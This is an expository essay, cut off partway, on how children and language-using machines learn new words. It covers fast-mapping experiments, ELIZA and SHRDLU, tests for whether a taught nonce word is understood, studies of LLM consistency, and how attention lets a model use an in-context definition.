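# Can a language-using machine understand new concepts? Learning new words from text, sight, action and conversation

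## What does it take to learn a new word?

Word learning is how a person or a language-using machine comes to understand and use a new word. Psychologists have run experiments on it with children since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out whether they can understand a new concept or only talk fluently about it. Many of these tests use a nonce word, a made-up word such as "dax". The learner cannot have met it before, so anything it knows about daxes in particular must come from the lesson.

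A two-year-old sits at a table with a cup, a ball and a pronged rubber object that she has never seen. An adult asks, "Can you get the dax?" and she hands over the pronged object. She has made a good guess about one object at one moment, which is not enough to say that she has learned the word.

### The parts of a word

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, used the word "wolf" to show what else there is to learn. A child who already knows some animal names must learn that "wolf" is an English word and a common noun. She must connect it to the broader term "animal" and the narrower term "Siberian wolf", and find out which creatures it refers to. If she used to call wolves "dog", she must also narrow her meaning of "dog" to exclude them.

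The same goes for "dax". The child has to remember the form, the string of sounds, well enough to recognize it tomorrow. She has to connect it to its referent, the thing in the world it refers to. She has to work out its range, such as whether a blue one, a broken one or one the size of a house is also a dax. And she has to learn how the word behaves in a sentence and which other words it belongs with.

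Children often know some of these pieces without the others. In *Beyond Fast Mapping*, Carey (2010) describes asking three-year-olds, as a control for a different experiment, to make it so that there was "tiv" water in a container. Adding and removing water were equally easy. About six weeks later, Carey played a game of opposites with the same children (up, down; little, big) and finished with "tiv". Most looked blank, but about a quarter answered "more" or "less". Those children had linked "tiv" with words for amounts, though nobody had told them what it meant.

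Children can remember a new verb's grammar in the same way. Swingley (2010) describes an experiment in *Fast Mapping and Slow Mapping in Children's Word Learning* in which 28-month-olds watched a film of two women talking about events it didn't show. Some children heard a made-up verb with an object ("blick the cat"), and others heard it without one ("she was blicking"). A day or two later, an experimenter told them to "find blicking" and showed them two scenes. Those who had heard the verb with an object looked longer at the scene with two participants. They had remembered the verb's grammar for a day or more while knowing almost nothing about its meaning.

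Grammar also narrows meaning. In Roger Brown's 1957 experiment, children saw a picture of hands emptying slushy stuff out of an odd container. They tended to think "sib" meant an object when told the picture showed "a sib", and the substance when told it showed "some sib". Carey describes a later experiment that compared "a dax" with the bare name "Dax". Children took the bare name to belong to one individual when the experimenter used it for a doll, but not for a box with ribbons. Their interpretation depended partly on their beliefs about what sort of thing gets a personal name.

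Other words can supply meaning even when there is nothing to look at. An English speaker can tell from "The gostak distims the doshes" that a gostak does something to some doshes. In *Rapid learning of word meanings from distributional and morpho-syntactic cues*, De Luca and Lupyan tested how much people can learn this way by giving adults a children's story in which nonsense replaced every content word, leaving only word endings and small words such as "the". Those who read the story were then better than those who had not at choosing the nonsense words' parts of speech and meanings.

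The effect is weaker, though, when readers don't know most of the surrounding words. In a second experiment, the researchers hid rare English words in the same story, replaced varying amounts of the rest with nonsense, and offered nine answers at once. Readers of the otherwise intact story scored 69% on meaning. Readers scored 59% when 60% of the other content words were replaced, and 44% when 90% were replaced, which was not reliably better than the 41% scored by people who had never seen the story.

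### A new name, a new combination or a new concept

A concept here means whatever lets a learner sort new cases, draw inferences and act, whether or not the learner has a name for it. A baker who can feel when dough has rested long enough has a concept of that state, even without a word for it. So how much a learner has to learn from a lesson about a dax depends on whether the learner already has the concept.

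A new word is easiest to learn when it is a new name for something familiar. For *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a set of test pictures that includes a plain chair called a "blomwich". Someone who already knows what a chair is only has to learn the label. Other pictures show new combinations of familiar things, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, or a lion with a bird's feathers. The rest show objects that resemble nothing in the real world.

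Even an object like that may not require a new concept in the full sense, since a viewer can often describe it with concepts they already have ("a lumpy thing with three stalks"). A word is harder to learn when the learner can't yet express its meaning. Carey's example is number words. Two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing to objects. At a certain stage, a child asked for one penny gives one, but when asked for two or four, the child grabs a handful that is no bigger for four than for two. Children stay at this stage for six to eight months before they work out what "two" means.

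Carey argues that these children must add to their stock of ideas, not just test guesses built from it, because no combination of the ideas they already have amounts to "seven". Carey recognizes that the long delay does not prove this, since a learner with a fixed stock of ideas but an enormous number of possible guesses would also be slow. The argument depends on whether the child's existing concepts can express the adult meaning. This makes it much harder to show that a learner has gained a concept than to show that it has learned a name.

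### Why pointing is not enough

In *What does it take to learn a word?*, Samuelson and McMurray retell a story that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine used in 1960 to describe the general difficulty of working out what a new word means. A linguist goes hunting with people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit hops past and one of the hunters shouts "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "hopping", "fluffy", "dinner" or "get it!" More pointing rules out some of these meanings, but any finite set of examples still fits endlessly many. For example, wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and rabbit fur.

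Children nonetheless settle on sensible meanings, and psychologists have described several biases that narrow the choice. Children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part, such as its ears. They also show a shape bias. A child who has learned that the pronged rubber thing is a dax will more readily extend the name to a blue thing of the same shape than to a ball of the same rubber. Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that each thing has one name. A child who knows "mug" and hears "grab it by the handle" can infer that "handle" means something other than the mug. The same assumption seems to lead the two-year-old to pick the dax rather than the cup or the ball.

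Learners can also work out what a word means by comparing the situations in which they hear it. *Slowing Down Fast Mapping* (Kucker, McMurray and Samuelson, 2015) gives the example of a child who hears "cup" while looking at a cup and a shoe on a table. She may link the word weakly to all three. When she hears it on other days, the cup is there each time but the shoe or the table is sometimes missing, so the word's links to the shoe and the table fade. Infants and adults can learn words this way even when no single occasion makes clear what the word refers to.

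Researchers disagree about where the biases come from. An older view is that children start with special knowledge about how words work. Samuelson and McMurray think that more general habits explain much of children's behavior. Head cameras show that toddlers often have only one or two objects in view when an adult names something, because their arms are short and their viewpoint is low. Toddlers are also drawn to new objects even when nobody is speaking, so a child who hands over the pronged thing in a test may have reasoned about names or may simply have reached for the newest item on the table. A narrow field of view can help the child find the right object, but it doesn't settle whether the word means the object, its color or what it is for, so it solves only part of Quine's problem.

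### One word for olive green

Carey and Bartlett ran the best-known study of how a single word is learned. They chose "chromium" as a name for olive green and had nursery-school teachers use it during ordinary activities, so the children did not know they were being taught. A teacher preparing a snack would point a child to two trays and say, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one."

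The main study followed 19 children aged between three years and three years ten months. Each heard the word "chromium" once from a teacher, and seven to ten days later a different adult tested them with a series of short tasks. Ten weeks after that, they heard the word from the teacher twice more and repeated the tasks. One task was to find "chromium" among nine colors. After the single exposure, 47% gave an answer that the researchers counted as correct, compared with 35% of 20 children who had never heard the word, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second round the figure rose to 63%, but the difference between the groups was still only suggestive.

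Other tests showed partial learning. Some children knew that "chromium" was a color without knowing which. Some stopped calling olive "green" but could not recall the new name ("I forgot"). Two decided that "chromium" was another word for green. Eight of the 19 showed no sign of learning anything, and only one had fully learned the word by the end.

The term fast mapping comes from this work and means linking a new word to a likely meaning after one or a few exposures. Carey and Bartlett saw it as the first step, followed by a long "extended mapping", and were impressed that a child could keep even a fragment of a word for a week. Later researchers emphasized the speed. Swingley points out that fewer than one in ten of the children in the original study seem to have linked "chromium" to olive green, and that later experiments made the task much easier, with plainer teaching, shorter delays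 and fewer options.

What the children already knew also mattered, and the first word in a new domain seems harder to learn than later ones. Children who knew nine or more color words did no better than those who knew four or fewer. But Carey and Bartlett cite a dissertation by Rice on 11 children of about the same age who knew no color words. They needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" for red objects. When Rice then taught them to tell "red" from "green", four still could not do it after 1,000 trials.

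### Five minutes later

In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) tested separately whether children could choose the right object and whether they could remember its name. They showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and one new one and asked for one of them by name. After a five-minute break, they tested the children's memory with three equally new objects: two that had been named in the first part and one that the child had seen but nobody had named. The children therefore couldn't succeed by picking whatever looked unfamiliar.

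Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, summarize an experiment in which children chose the familiar object 73% of the time when asked for it and the new object 69% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Five minutes later they were at chance. In a shorter version with a single new name, 12 of 20 children picked the right object at first, but only three of those 12 found it again after the break, compared with the four expected from guessing.

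Two-year-olds can remember a new word, however. In Horst and Samuelson's experiments, they remembered the first four names when the adult also named the objects directly. Kucker and Samuelson let children handle the new objects for a minute or two beforehand, and 10 of the 13 who then chose correctly still knew the name after the break. Hearing the new words in advance did not help, as only 6 of 18 remembered. A child who is still working out what an object is seems to have little attention left for its name.

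Age also matters. Bion, Borovsky and Fernald (2013), in *Fast mapping, slow learning*, tracked where children looked and found no sign that they retained new words at 24 months and fragile signs at 30 months. But Spiegel and Halberda, in *Rapid fast-mapping abilities in 2-year-olds*, tested 72 two-year-olds and found that they did retain new names within a ten-minute session. The review *Remembering New Words* describes an experiment by Vlach and Sandhofer in which an adult shook the object, repeated its name and had the child say it. Just over 60% of three-year-olds remembered the word a month later, compared with roughly 10% without that help.

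Together, these experiments show that a correct choice in the moment is poor evidence that someone has learned a word. Inferring what a word means may not even help people remember it. In the experiments in *Where's the Advantage?*, children and adults remembered names they had worked out by mutual exclusivity no better after five minutes than names they had matched in other ways, and they forgot the worked-out names faster. Kucker and colleagues go further and treat choosing a meaning and learning a word as separate processes that run side by side, one for acting sensibly now and one for slowly building a vocabulary. They see slow learning as an advantage, since "chicken" can be a bird, a meal or a taunt, and a child who committed fully to the first meaning they met would have a lot to unlearn.

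### What a language model is

A language model encounters new words under very different conditions. It is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, that developers have trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare or invented word is split into several, so "dax" might become "d" and "ax". The model therefore receives an invented word as an unfamiliar sequence of familiar tokens.

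Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and a whole reply builds up in this way. Researchers can also use the probabilities to measure how strongly a model expects a particular word. If a nonce word has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the probability of the whole word is their product, 0.36. Since long words would always come out lower, Tür and colleagues take the logarithm of each token's probability and average them:

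(1/N) × [log P(t₁ | C) + log P(t₂ | t₁, C) + … + log P(t_N | t₁ … t_(N−1), C)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the word, t₁ to t_N are the tokens, and C is everything that came before the word. The vertical bar means "given".

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically many billions of numbers that are set during training. Training uses an immense quantity of text written by people. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more likely. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks instead of just continuing a document. A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input.

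When people use a model, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes. The context is the text that goes into the model each time it predicts a token, including the conversation so far. If a user writes that a dax is a cup with two handles, and a few lines later asks whether a dax would suit someone with a weak grip, the definition is still in the context and can shape the answer. Using information from the current conversation in this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Once the definition is no longer in the context, the model has no record in its weights that the user gave it.

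The other route is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. A developer might fine-tune a model on thousands of sentences about daxes. Then, even in a new conversation that didn't define the word, the model could use whatever it had gained from that training.

Asking whether a language model has learned a word means asking both what it can do while the definition is in its context and what remains in its weights. Children don't have this sharp division, since hearing a word leaves some mark on the brain, however faint. A model that has only read a definition in its context therefore only loosely resembles a two-year-old who picks the right object but loses its name within five minutes. The child forgot something, whereas the model never stored the definition in its weights.

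### Two meanings of "grounding"

Researchers use the word "grounding" for two unrelated things. Referential grounding is whatever connects a word, or a state inside the learner, to the things it is about, such as the link between the word "chromium" and the color olive green. Conversational grounding is what partners in a conversation do to make sure they have understood each other. For example, when Carey and Bartlett's teachers asked for the chromium tray, most children in the first trial of the method checked before fetching it, with questions such as "You mean this one?"

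People can understand each other without connecting a word to the world, and a learner can make that connection without a partner. Carey and Bartlett noted that a child asked for the "chromium" tray could bring the correct one by attending only to "not the red one". She and her teacher would then have understood each other about the tray, though she had not connected "chromium" to anything. Someone who learns color names alone, from the labels on tins of paint, does connect the words to colors, but has no partner to check them with.

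## How can understanding be told from fluent scripted conversation?

The child who fetches the chromium tray because it isn't the red one responds correctly without connecting the new word to anything. This is even easier in conversation, where a reply only has to sound sensible. The best-known case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Users typed to it, and it typed back in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

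### A made-up word in ELIZA

Weizenbaum (1966) explained his program ELIZA by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am". The foreigner can still ask, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" This requires only a template that separates "I am" from the words that follow, and a stock phrase to put in front of those words, whatever they mean.

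ELIZA does the same with a longer list of templates. It scans a sentence for keywords, swapping "I" for "you" and "my" for "your". The highest-ranking keyword determines which templates the program tries. A template cuts the sentence into numbered pieces, and a rule attached to the template joins some of those pieces to ready-made words. The keywords, templates and rules together make up a script. Weizenbaum published the whole therapist script, so anyone can work out how ELIZA handles a word he never thought of.

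Suppose a user types "I need a dax". The program changes "I" to "you", and the result fits this template:

(0 YOU (* WANT NEED) 0)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the inner bracket matches either "want" or "need". The fourth piece is therefore "a dax". The first rule for this template is:

(WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT 4)

ELIZA replaces the 4 in the rule with the fourth piece of the user's sentence, producing a question about what it would mean to the user to get a dax. The next time the template matches, ELIZA uses the next rule, which produces a question about why the user wants one.

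Now the user tries to teach ELIZA the word by typing "A dax is a cup with two handles." The script has no keyword for any part of this sentence, so the program replies with one of its stock remarks, the first of which is "I am not sure I understand you fully". It would give the same reply to "It rained in Boston", so the remark is not evidence that it has noticed a gap in its understanding. If the user then types "What is a dax", the keyword is "what", and ELIZA answers, "Why do you ask".

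ELIZA can even appear to remember the word. When the user types "My dax is broken", the program replies "Your dax is broken" and saves another version of the sentence. Later, when the user types something without a keyword, it may reply "Earlier you said your dax is broken". It has stored the word as a string of letters and still doesn't use the definition. If the user typed "blick" instead of "dax" throughout the conversation, nothing else would change.

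The script treats a few words differently. For example, it labels "mother" as a family word, so a sentence about the user's mother can prompt a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum admitted that a script is, loosely, a model of some aspects of the world. But the script's writer supplies that model, and users can't add to it by talking.

These rules are enough to produce the conversation that made the program famous. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running the original code, found in Weizenbaum's archives, with a corrected copy of the 1966 script. The program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

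Much of ELIZA's apparent understanding also came from its role as a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users read understanding into its replies in the same way. His test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, not whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions, if only because it discarded almost everything users typed.

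### SHRDLU and the steeple

A few years later, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT, a program that could use a word that was new to it. SHRDLU simulated a robot arm that moved colored blocks and pyramids around a table, and it discussed them with a user in typed English. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) reprints a conversation of 44 numbered exchanges and comments on what the program was doing at each point.

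Near the end, the user begins a question with "does a steeple", and the program interrupts to say that it doesn't know the word "steeple". The user defines it as a stack that "contains two green cubes and a pyramid", and the program replies, "I understand." The user asks whether there are any steeples now, and the program answers no. When the user types "build one", the arm takes a red cube and two pyramids off a large green cube, then stacks two green cubes and a tall red pyramid.

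The program's behavior after it said "I understand" is much better evidence of understanding than the words themselves, which are no better evidence than anything ELIZA typed. It correctly said there were no steeples, even though a green cube on the table was already holding up a red cube and two pyramids, which is close to being one. It also built a steeple without being told how, and cleared the green cube first because the plan required it.

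The program had added the definition to its dictionary in a form that fitted the words already there. The summary *Winograd's SHRDLU* describes a dictionary in two parts, one for how a word behaves in a sentence and one for what it means. "Cube", for example, was listed as a noun for rectangular things that the arm can move, and the program checked that the object was a block and that its sides were equal.

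Longer descriptions become longer lists of checks. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the program looks for a block, checks that it is red and has equal sides, looks for a pyramid, and checks that the block supports it. If a check fails, the program goes back to its last choice and tries another object. Similarly, the entry for "steeple" would tell the program to find a stack, then two green cubes and a pyramid that are parts of it. The word "parts" matters because Winograd gave "contain" two meanings, one for a box with things inside it and another for a stack made up of things.

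The program could use such a list to check whether there was a steeple on the table. It could also treat the list as a goal, because the dictionary's concepts were connected to procedures for moving things. To clear the top of a block, for example, it removed whatever it found there and checked again until nothing was left. So one sentence of teaching changed both what SHRDLU could recognize and what it could build. The arm would have built the same thing if the user had said "dax" instead of "steeple", but it would have had to build something else if the user had said "red cubes" instead of "green cubes". ELIZA's replies, by contrast, don't depend on the definition.

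SHRDLU also drew conclusions from other things users told it. Earlier in the conversation, the user says they own all the blocks that aren't red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. When the user then asks, "do i own the box?", the program answers no, because the box contains a pyramid and so counts as supporting one. This meets Weizenbaum's standard, at least on a small scale.

The scale was very small, though. Winograd had supplied every concept in the definition of a steeple, so the program gained a new combination of old concepts and a name for it. He had deliberately left even ownership open as a property for users to fill in. If the user had defined a steeple as the pointed part of a church, the program would presumably have stopped again at "church". Ben-Avi points out in *Shrdlu* that the program knew only about blocks, and very little about those. It also relied on the assumption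 that its facts implied everything it needed to know about its world. That works on a table where the program has a record of every object, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a city has any steeples.

The exchange is also only one demonstration with one word, in a conversation that Winograd, the program's designer, chose to publish. He warned that a program's output can be deceptive, because a designer can pick a problem that some special-purpose trick will solve. People believe SHRDLU did more than ELIZA mostly because Winograd explained how it worked.

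### A table of every conversation

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect conversation would not prove that a machine was intelligent if the examiner had only its replies to go on.

Block's argument starts with a test of fixed length, such as an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and a keyboard has only so many keys, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Imagine that a team writes out every conversation in which one side's part makes sense, and stores them all in a machine. When the examiner types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and types the next line. When the examiner answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Every reply is sensible, but the machine only looks them up, and any intelligence in them belongs to the team. Block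 concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not just on whether it can produce sensible ones.

One objection is that nobody could build such a table. Suppose the examiner has only ten sensible choices for each word. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages, but only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if each message took up only one atom, the 80-word messages alone would use them all.

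Block accepted that the machine could not exist in practice. His target was the idea that intelligence simply is the ability to give sensible replies, and a machine that is merely possible in principle is enough to refute a definition like that. But the size of the table still matters to anyone testing a real machine. Since a real machine can't have stored every conversation, one that gets through a long and varied test must be producing its replies more economically. The examiner then has to find out whether it is using what people tell it or relying on cheaper tricks like ELIZA's. (Whether following rules could ever amount to grasping meaning, as John Searle's Chinese room argument denies, is a separate dispute.)

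Stored answers are much less useful when an examiner makes up a word and its definition on the spot. If a definition has four parts and there are 50 options for each, there are 6.25 million possible definitions. If the examiner teaches two words and asks a question that involves both, there are about 39 trillion pairs of definitions to prepare for. Block's imaginary table covers everything anyone could type, so it would still contain the answers, and invented words don't refute his argument. But they would make a real store of prepared answers fail within a few sentences.

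A template is harder to rule out. ELIZA can handle any made-up word because it only has to copy it. A slightly better script could answer Y whenever the user has stated that an X is a Y and later asks what an X is. To catch a script like that, the examiner needs questions whose answers depend on the definition but do not appear in it.

### Tests for a taught word

Winograd suggested judging a listener's understanding in a dialogue by whether it answers a question appropriately, tries to carry out a request, or later does something that depends on a fact it was told. The same idea can be used to design a series of tests for a single taught word. The table uses the definition "A dax is anything that is both wooden and upside down."

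| Test | Example | How a learner could pass without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | "What is a dax?" | By copying the definition |
| Apply it to new cases | Is an overturned oak rowboat a dax? | By saying yes to everything |
| Reject near misses | Is an overturned plastic rowboat a dax? | By saying no to everything |
| Combine it with other words | "Put the smaller dax beside the lamp." | By guessing from the rest of the sentence |
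| Draw inferences | Would soup stay in a bowl that is a dax? | By guessing no |
| Accept a correction | "Sorry, a dax is wooden and wet." Is a dry overturned chair still a dax? | By reversing its last answer |
| Keep it | The same questions a week later, without the definition | By finding a saved copy of the definition |

No single row is enough to show understanding. New cases and near misses have to be tested together, because a learner that says yes to everything gets every real dax right and every near miss wrong.

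Inference needs the most care, because some inferences depend only on the form of the sentences. Winograd describes an earlier program, SIR, that could accept statements such as "A nostril is part of a nose", "A nose is part of a person" and "A professor is a teacher". Given also that a teacher is a person, it could infer that a nostril is part of a professor. It could have done the same with made-up words like "dax" and "blick", since it needed only its built-in rules for "part of" and "is a". To answer the question about soup, the learner has to combine "upside down" with what it knows about bowls and liquids, because the definition doesn't mention soup and the usual association between bowls and soup suggests the wrong answer.

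A learner can say "You're right, I apologize" without understanding a correction, so the test is whether its later answers change. After the correction in the table, the dry overturned chair is no longer a dax, and a wet log lying on the ground becomes one. A learner that apologizes but still sorts objects by the old definition has failed the test.

These tests don't form a strict order. Winograd observed that people constantly use the words "chair", "stool" and "bench" but cannot define them exactly. So failing to define a word is weak evidence against understanding it, just as repeating a definition is weak evidence for it. Retaining a word also depends partly on storage. A person with severe memory loss might understand "dax" perfectly for ten minutes, and failing a test the next week would not show that they had never understood it.

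### Ruling out other explanations

A learner may answer these questions correctly for reasons unrelated to the lesson, so experimenters use several controls to rule those reasons out.

One way to tell them apart is to test the machine with a nonce word, which is a word invented for the test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) extends the idea to whole invented languages. In one translation task, random strings had a median similarity score of 0, compared with 0.40 for the language model OLMo, 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Qwen. The models were clearly not just producing noise, but random strings are easy to beat. A stricter test would compare each model's score with the score it gets without the lesson.

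Comparing taught learners with untaught ones matters because people who have not been taught a word often do surprisingly well. The untaught children in Carey and Bartlett's study and the untaught adults in De Luca and Lupyan's did, and without those groups both lessons would have looked more effective than they were. Similarly, partners who have worked out a name between them should be compared with partners who share no history.

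Definitions should also go against what the learner is used to. If a dax were a small furry pet that chases mice, a learner could treat "dax" as another word for "cat" and answer almost every question from what it already knew about cats. Names for objects rarely depend on which way up the object is, so a learner that falls back on habit will get the wooden, upside-down dax wrong.

The last two controls are to repeat each question and to reword it. Repetition matters for language models because the software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Winograd illustrates the need for rewording with STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English. It could find "the number of customers Tom gets" by treating the whole phrase as the name of an unknown quantity. But if someone then asked how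 many people buy things from Tom, it could not connect "buy" with "customers".

### A test with its chance level

In such a test for the dax, the examiner might give the definition and then ask 12 questions, each about a different kind of object. The question about chairs offers four descriptions: an oak chair with its legs in the air, an oak chair standing normally, a plastic chair with its legs in the air, and a plastic chair standing normally. The learner has to pick the dax. The descriptions avoid the words "wooden" and "upside down", so matching words won't help.

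Someone who guesses has a 1 in 4 chance on each question and will get three right on average. The chance of guessing at least seven correctly is about 1.4%, so a score of seven would be good evidence that the learner had picked up something.

The learner might have picked up only half the definition, though. If it remembers "wooden" and forgets the rest, it can discard both plastic chairs and guess between the other two. It then has a 1 in 2 chance on each question and will get six right on average. It would quite often score seven or more, which is enough to reject pure guessing, but it would score ten or more only about 1.9% of the time. So it takes ten correct answers to reject the idea that the learner knows only half the meaning.

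An untaught learner should score about three. If it scores much higher, it can guess the answers from the questions, perhaps because an upside-down oak chair is the oddest thing on the list. Toddlers reach for the newest object on the table, and a language model might similarly prefer the most unusual option. The examiner can check by teaching another group that a dax is anything plastic and the right way up, then asking the same questions. A learner that always picks the oddest item would get full marks under the original definition but none under the new one.

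### Correct definitions, wrong uses

A learner can do very well on the first row of the table and badly on the next few. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in concepts that models already knew from training. They named it after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to produce words that fit it, and then seems to recognize that its words don't rhyme.

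Their explanation starts with why exams work for people. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and call the correct rule f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore expose every mistake that people actually make. The researchers call the smallest such set of questions a keystone set, S. For any interpretation f that a person might have:

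if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have. It could then agree with f* on every question in S and still be wrong on other questions, so passing the exam would not show the same thing about the model as it does about a person.

The experiment tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly. On average, the models failed 40% of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. The researchers reported this rate as 0.55 because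 they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate query which it had written. With the scores halved again to undo the paper's doubling, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. So some of the failures seem to come from inconsistency rather than a stable but mistaken idea of the concept.

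A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers did not measure how often people do this. The objection is strong because the researchers' argument depends on people and models failing in different ways. Carey's two-year-olds, who can count aloud before they know what "two" means, show a similar gap between words and use. The researchers answer with examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but these are less convincing than a score from real people would have been.

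The critique also questions the psychology examples, which were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioral scientists labeled them, but whether a post shows a particular bias can be a matter of opinion. The critique's complaint about the doubled numbers is only partly right, because it halves the results of all three tasks when the researchers had doubled only the result of the yes-or-no task. The two 40% figures are therefore ordinary error rates.

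A stricter examiner might ask for a few correct uses as well as a definition. The researchers simulated this by counting only the concepts that a model had both defined correctly and classified correctly several times. The models did only modestly better on further questions about these concepts. For these models, neither a good definition nor a few correct uses reliably showed that the next use would be correct. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates may not match those of current systems.

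### Right once and right every time

Current models do much better on simple questions, but they still make occasional mistakes that are hard to predict. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. None of the questions involves learning a new word, but the scoring, which combines repetition and rewording, would also suit a test of word learning.

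The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order or the picture but keep the task the same. Every model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the percentage of correct answers. The strict score is the probability that, when four of the six answers to each question in a family are picked at random, all 16 are correct.

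If a model gets c of its six answers to one question right, the probability that four picked at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. With five correct answers the result is 5/15, or one third. The strict score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions. So a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has an ordinary score of 96% and a strict score of 33%.

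The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary measure and averaged 86% on the strict one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% and 92.4%. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each attempt, regardless of the question, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on a few questions.

When one of the 12 best models made a mistake on one question in a family, it usually answered the other three correctly all six times. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail similar ones. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the mistakes don't come from a missing ability, since a model that couldn't do the task should fail the whole family. Something about a particular picture or wording seems to cause the mistakes, often in many models at once. In one spatial reasoning family,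 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, so most of them reveal little about how models handle words. Another 8% are more relevant to taught words, because the model either accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle after the examiner had changed a key condition. A learner that made the same mistake with a taught word would follow its old habits instead of the new definition.

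These scores don't show how often models fail everyday easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were building the test. The scores also don't show that models are less consistent than people, because people did not try the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%. Four people tried each original question once, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time.

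## How does a language model use a word defined in the conversation?

Suppose again that a user defines a dax as a cup with two handles, then asks a language model whether a dax would suit someone with a weak grip. A good answer is yes, because that person could hold it with both hands. The definition doesn't mention hands, so the model has to combine it with what it learned about cups in training. Researchers understand several steps of this process well, but their account of the whole process combines findings from studies of other kinds of text.

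### Following "dax" through the model

A model's fixed set of tokens can spell any word, real or invented, as Ciaccio, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta point out in *Evaluating Lexical Proficiency in Neural Language Models* (2025). If "dax" splits into "d" and "ax", the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each piece. These numbers come from training, so the vector for "ax" reflects how people use "ax" and the longer words that contain it, but holds no information about cups.

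The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where they pick up information from the surrounding text. Attention heads move this information around, and each layer has several of them working in parallel. As *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) explains, a head has three sets of weights, which turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this token, the key represents the kind that a token can supply, and the value is the information itself. To work out how much the current token should take from token j, the head multiplies the query q by the key kⱼ, number by number, and adds up the results. It then compares the total with the totals for the other tokens:

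weight on token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum runs over the current token and every token before it. If three tokens have totals of 3, 1 and 0 after division by √d, the head takes about 84% of its information from the first, 11% from the second and 4% from the third. The model adds this mixture to the current token's vector.

The model computes each token's vector from that token and the text before it. The first "dax" is at the start of the definition, before "cup", so its vector can't represent a two-handled cup. But the vector for "handles" can include the information that the sentence is about a dax. When "dax" appears again in the question, the model can use the vectors for "handles" and the words near it to compute a vector for "dax" that represents a two-handled cup.

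All of this is certain because engineers designed the models to work this way, but researchers have to run experiments to find out what each head learns to do. Those experiments have firmly established that some heads copy. Olsson and colleagues described one type, the induction head, in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Once the model has written "d", such a head would make "ax" more likely. This helps explain how a model can spell a word it has never seen, although ELIZA could copy words too.

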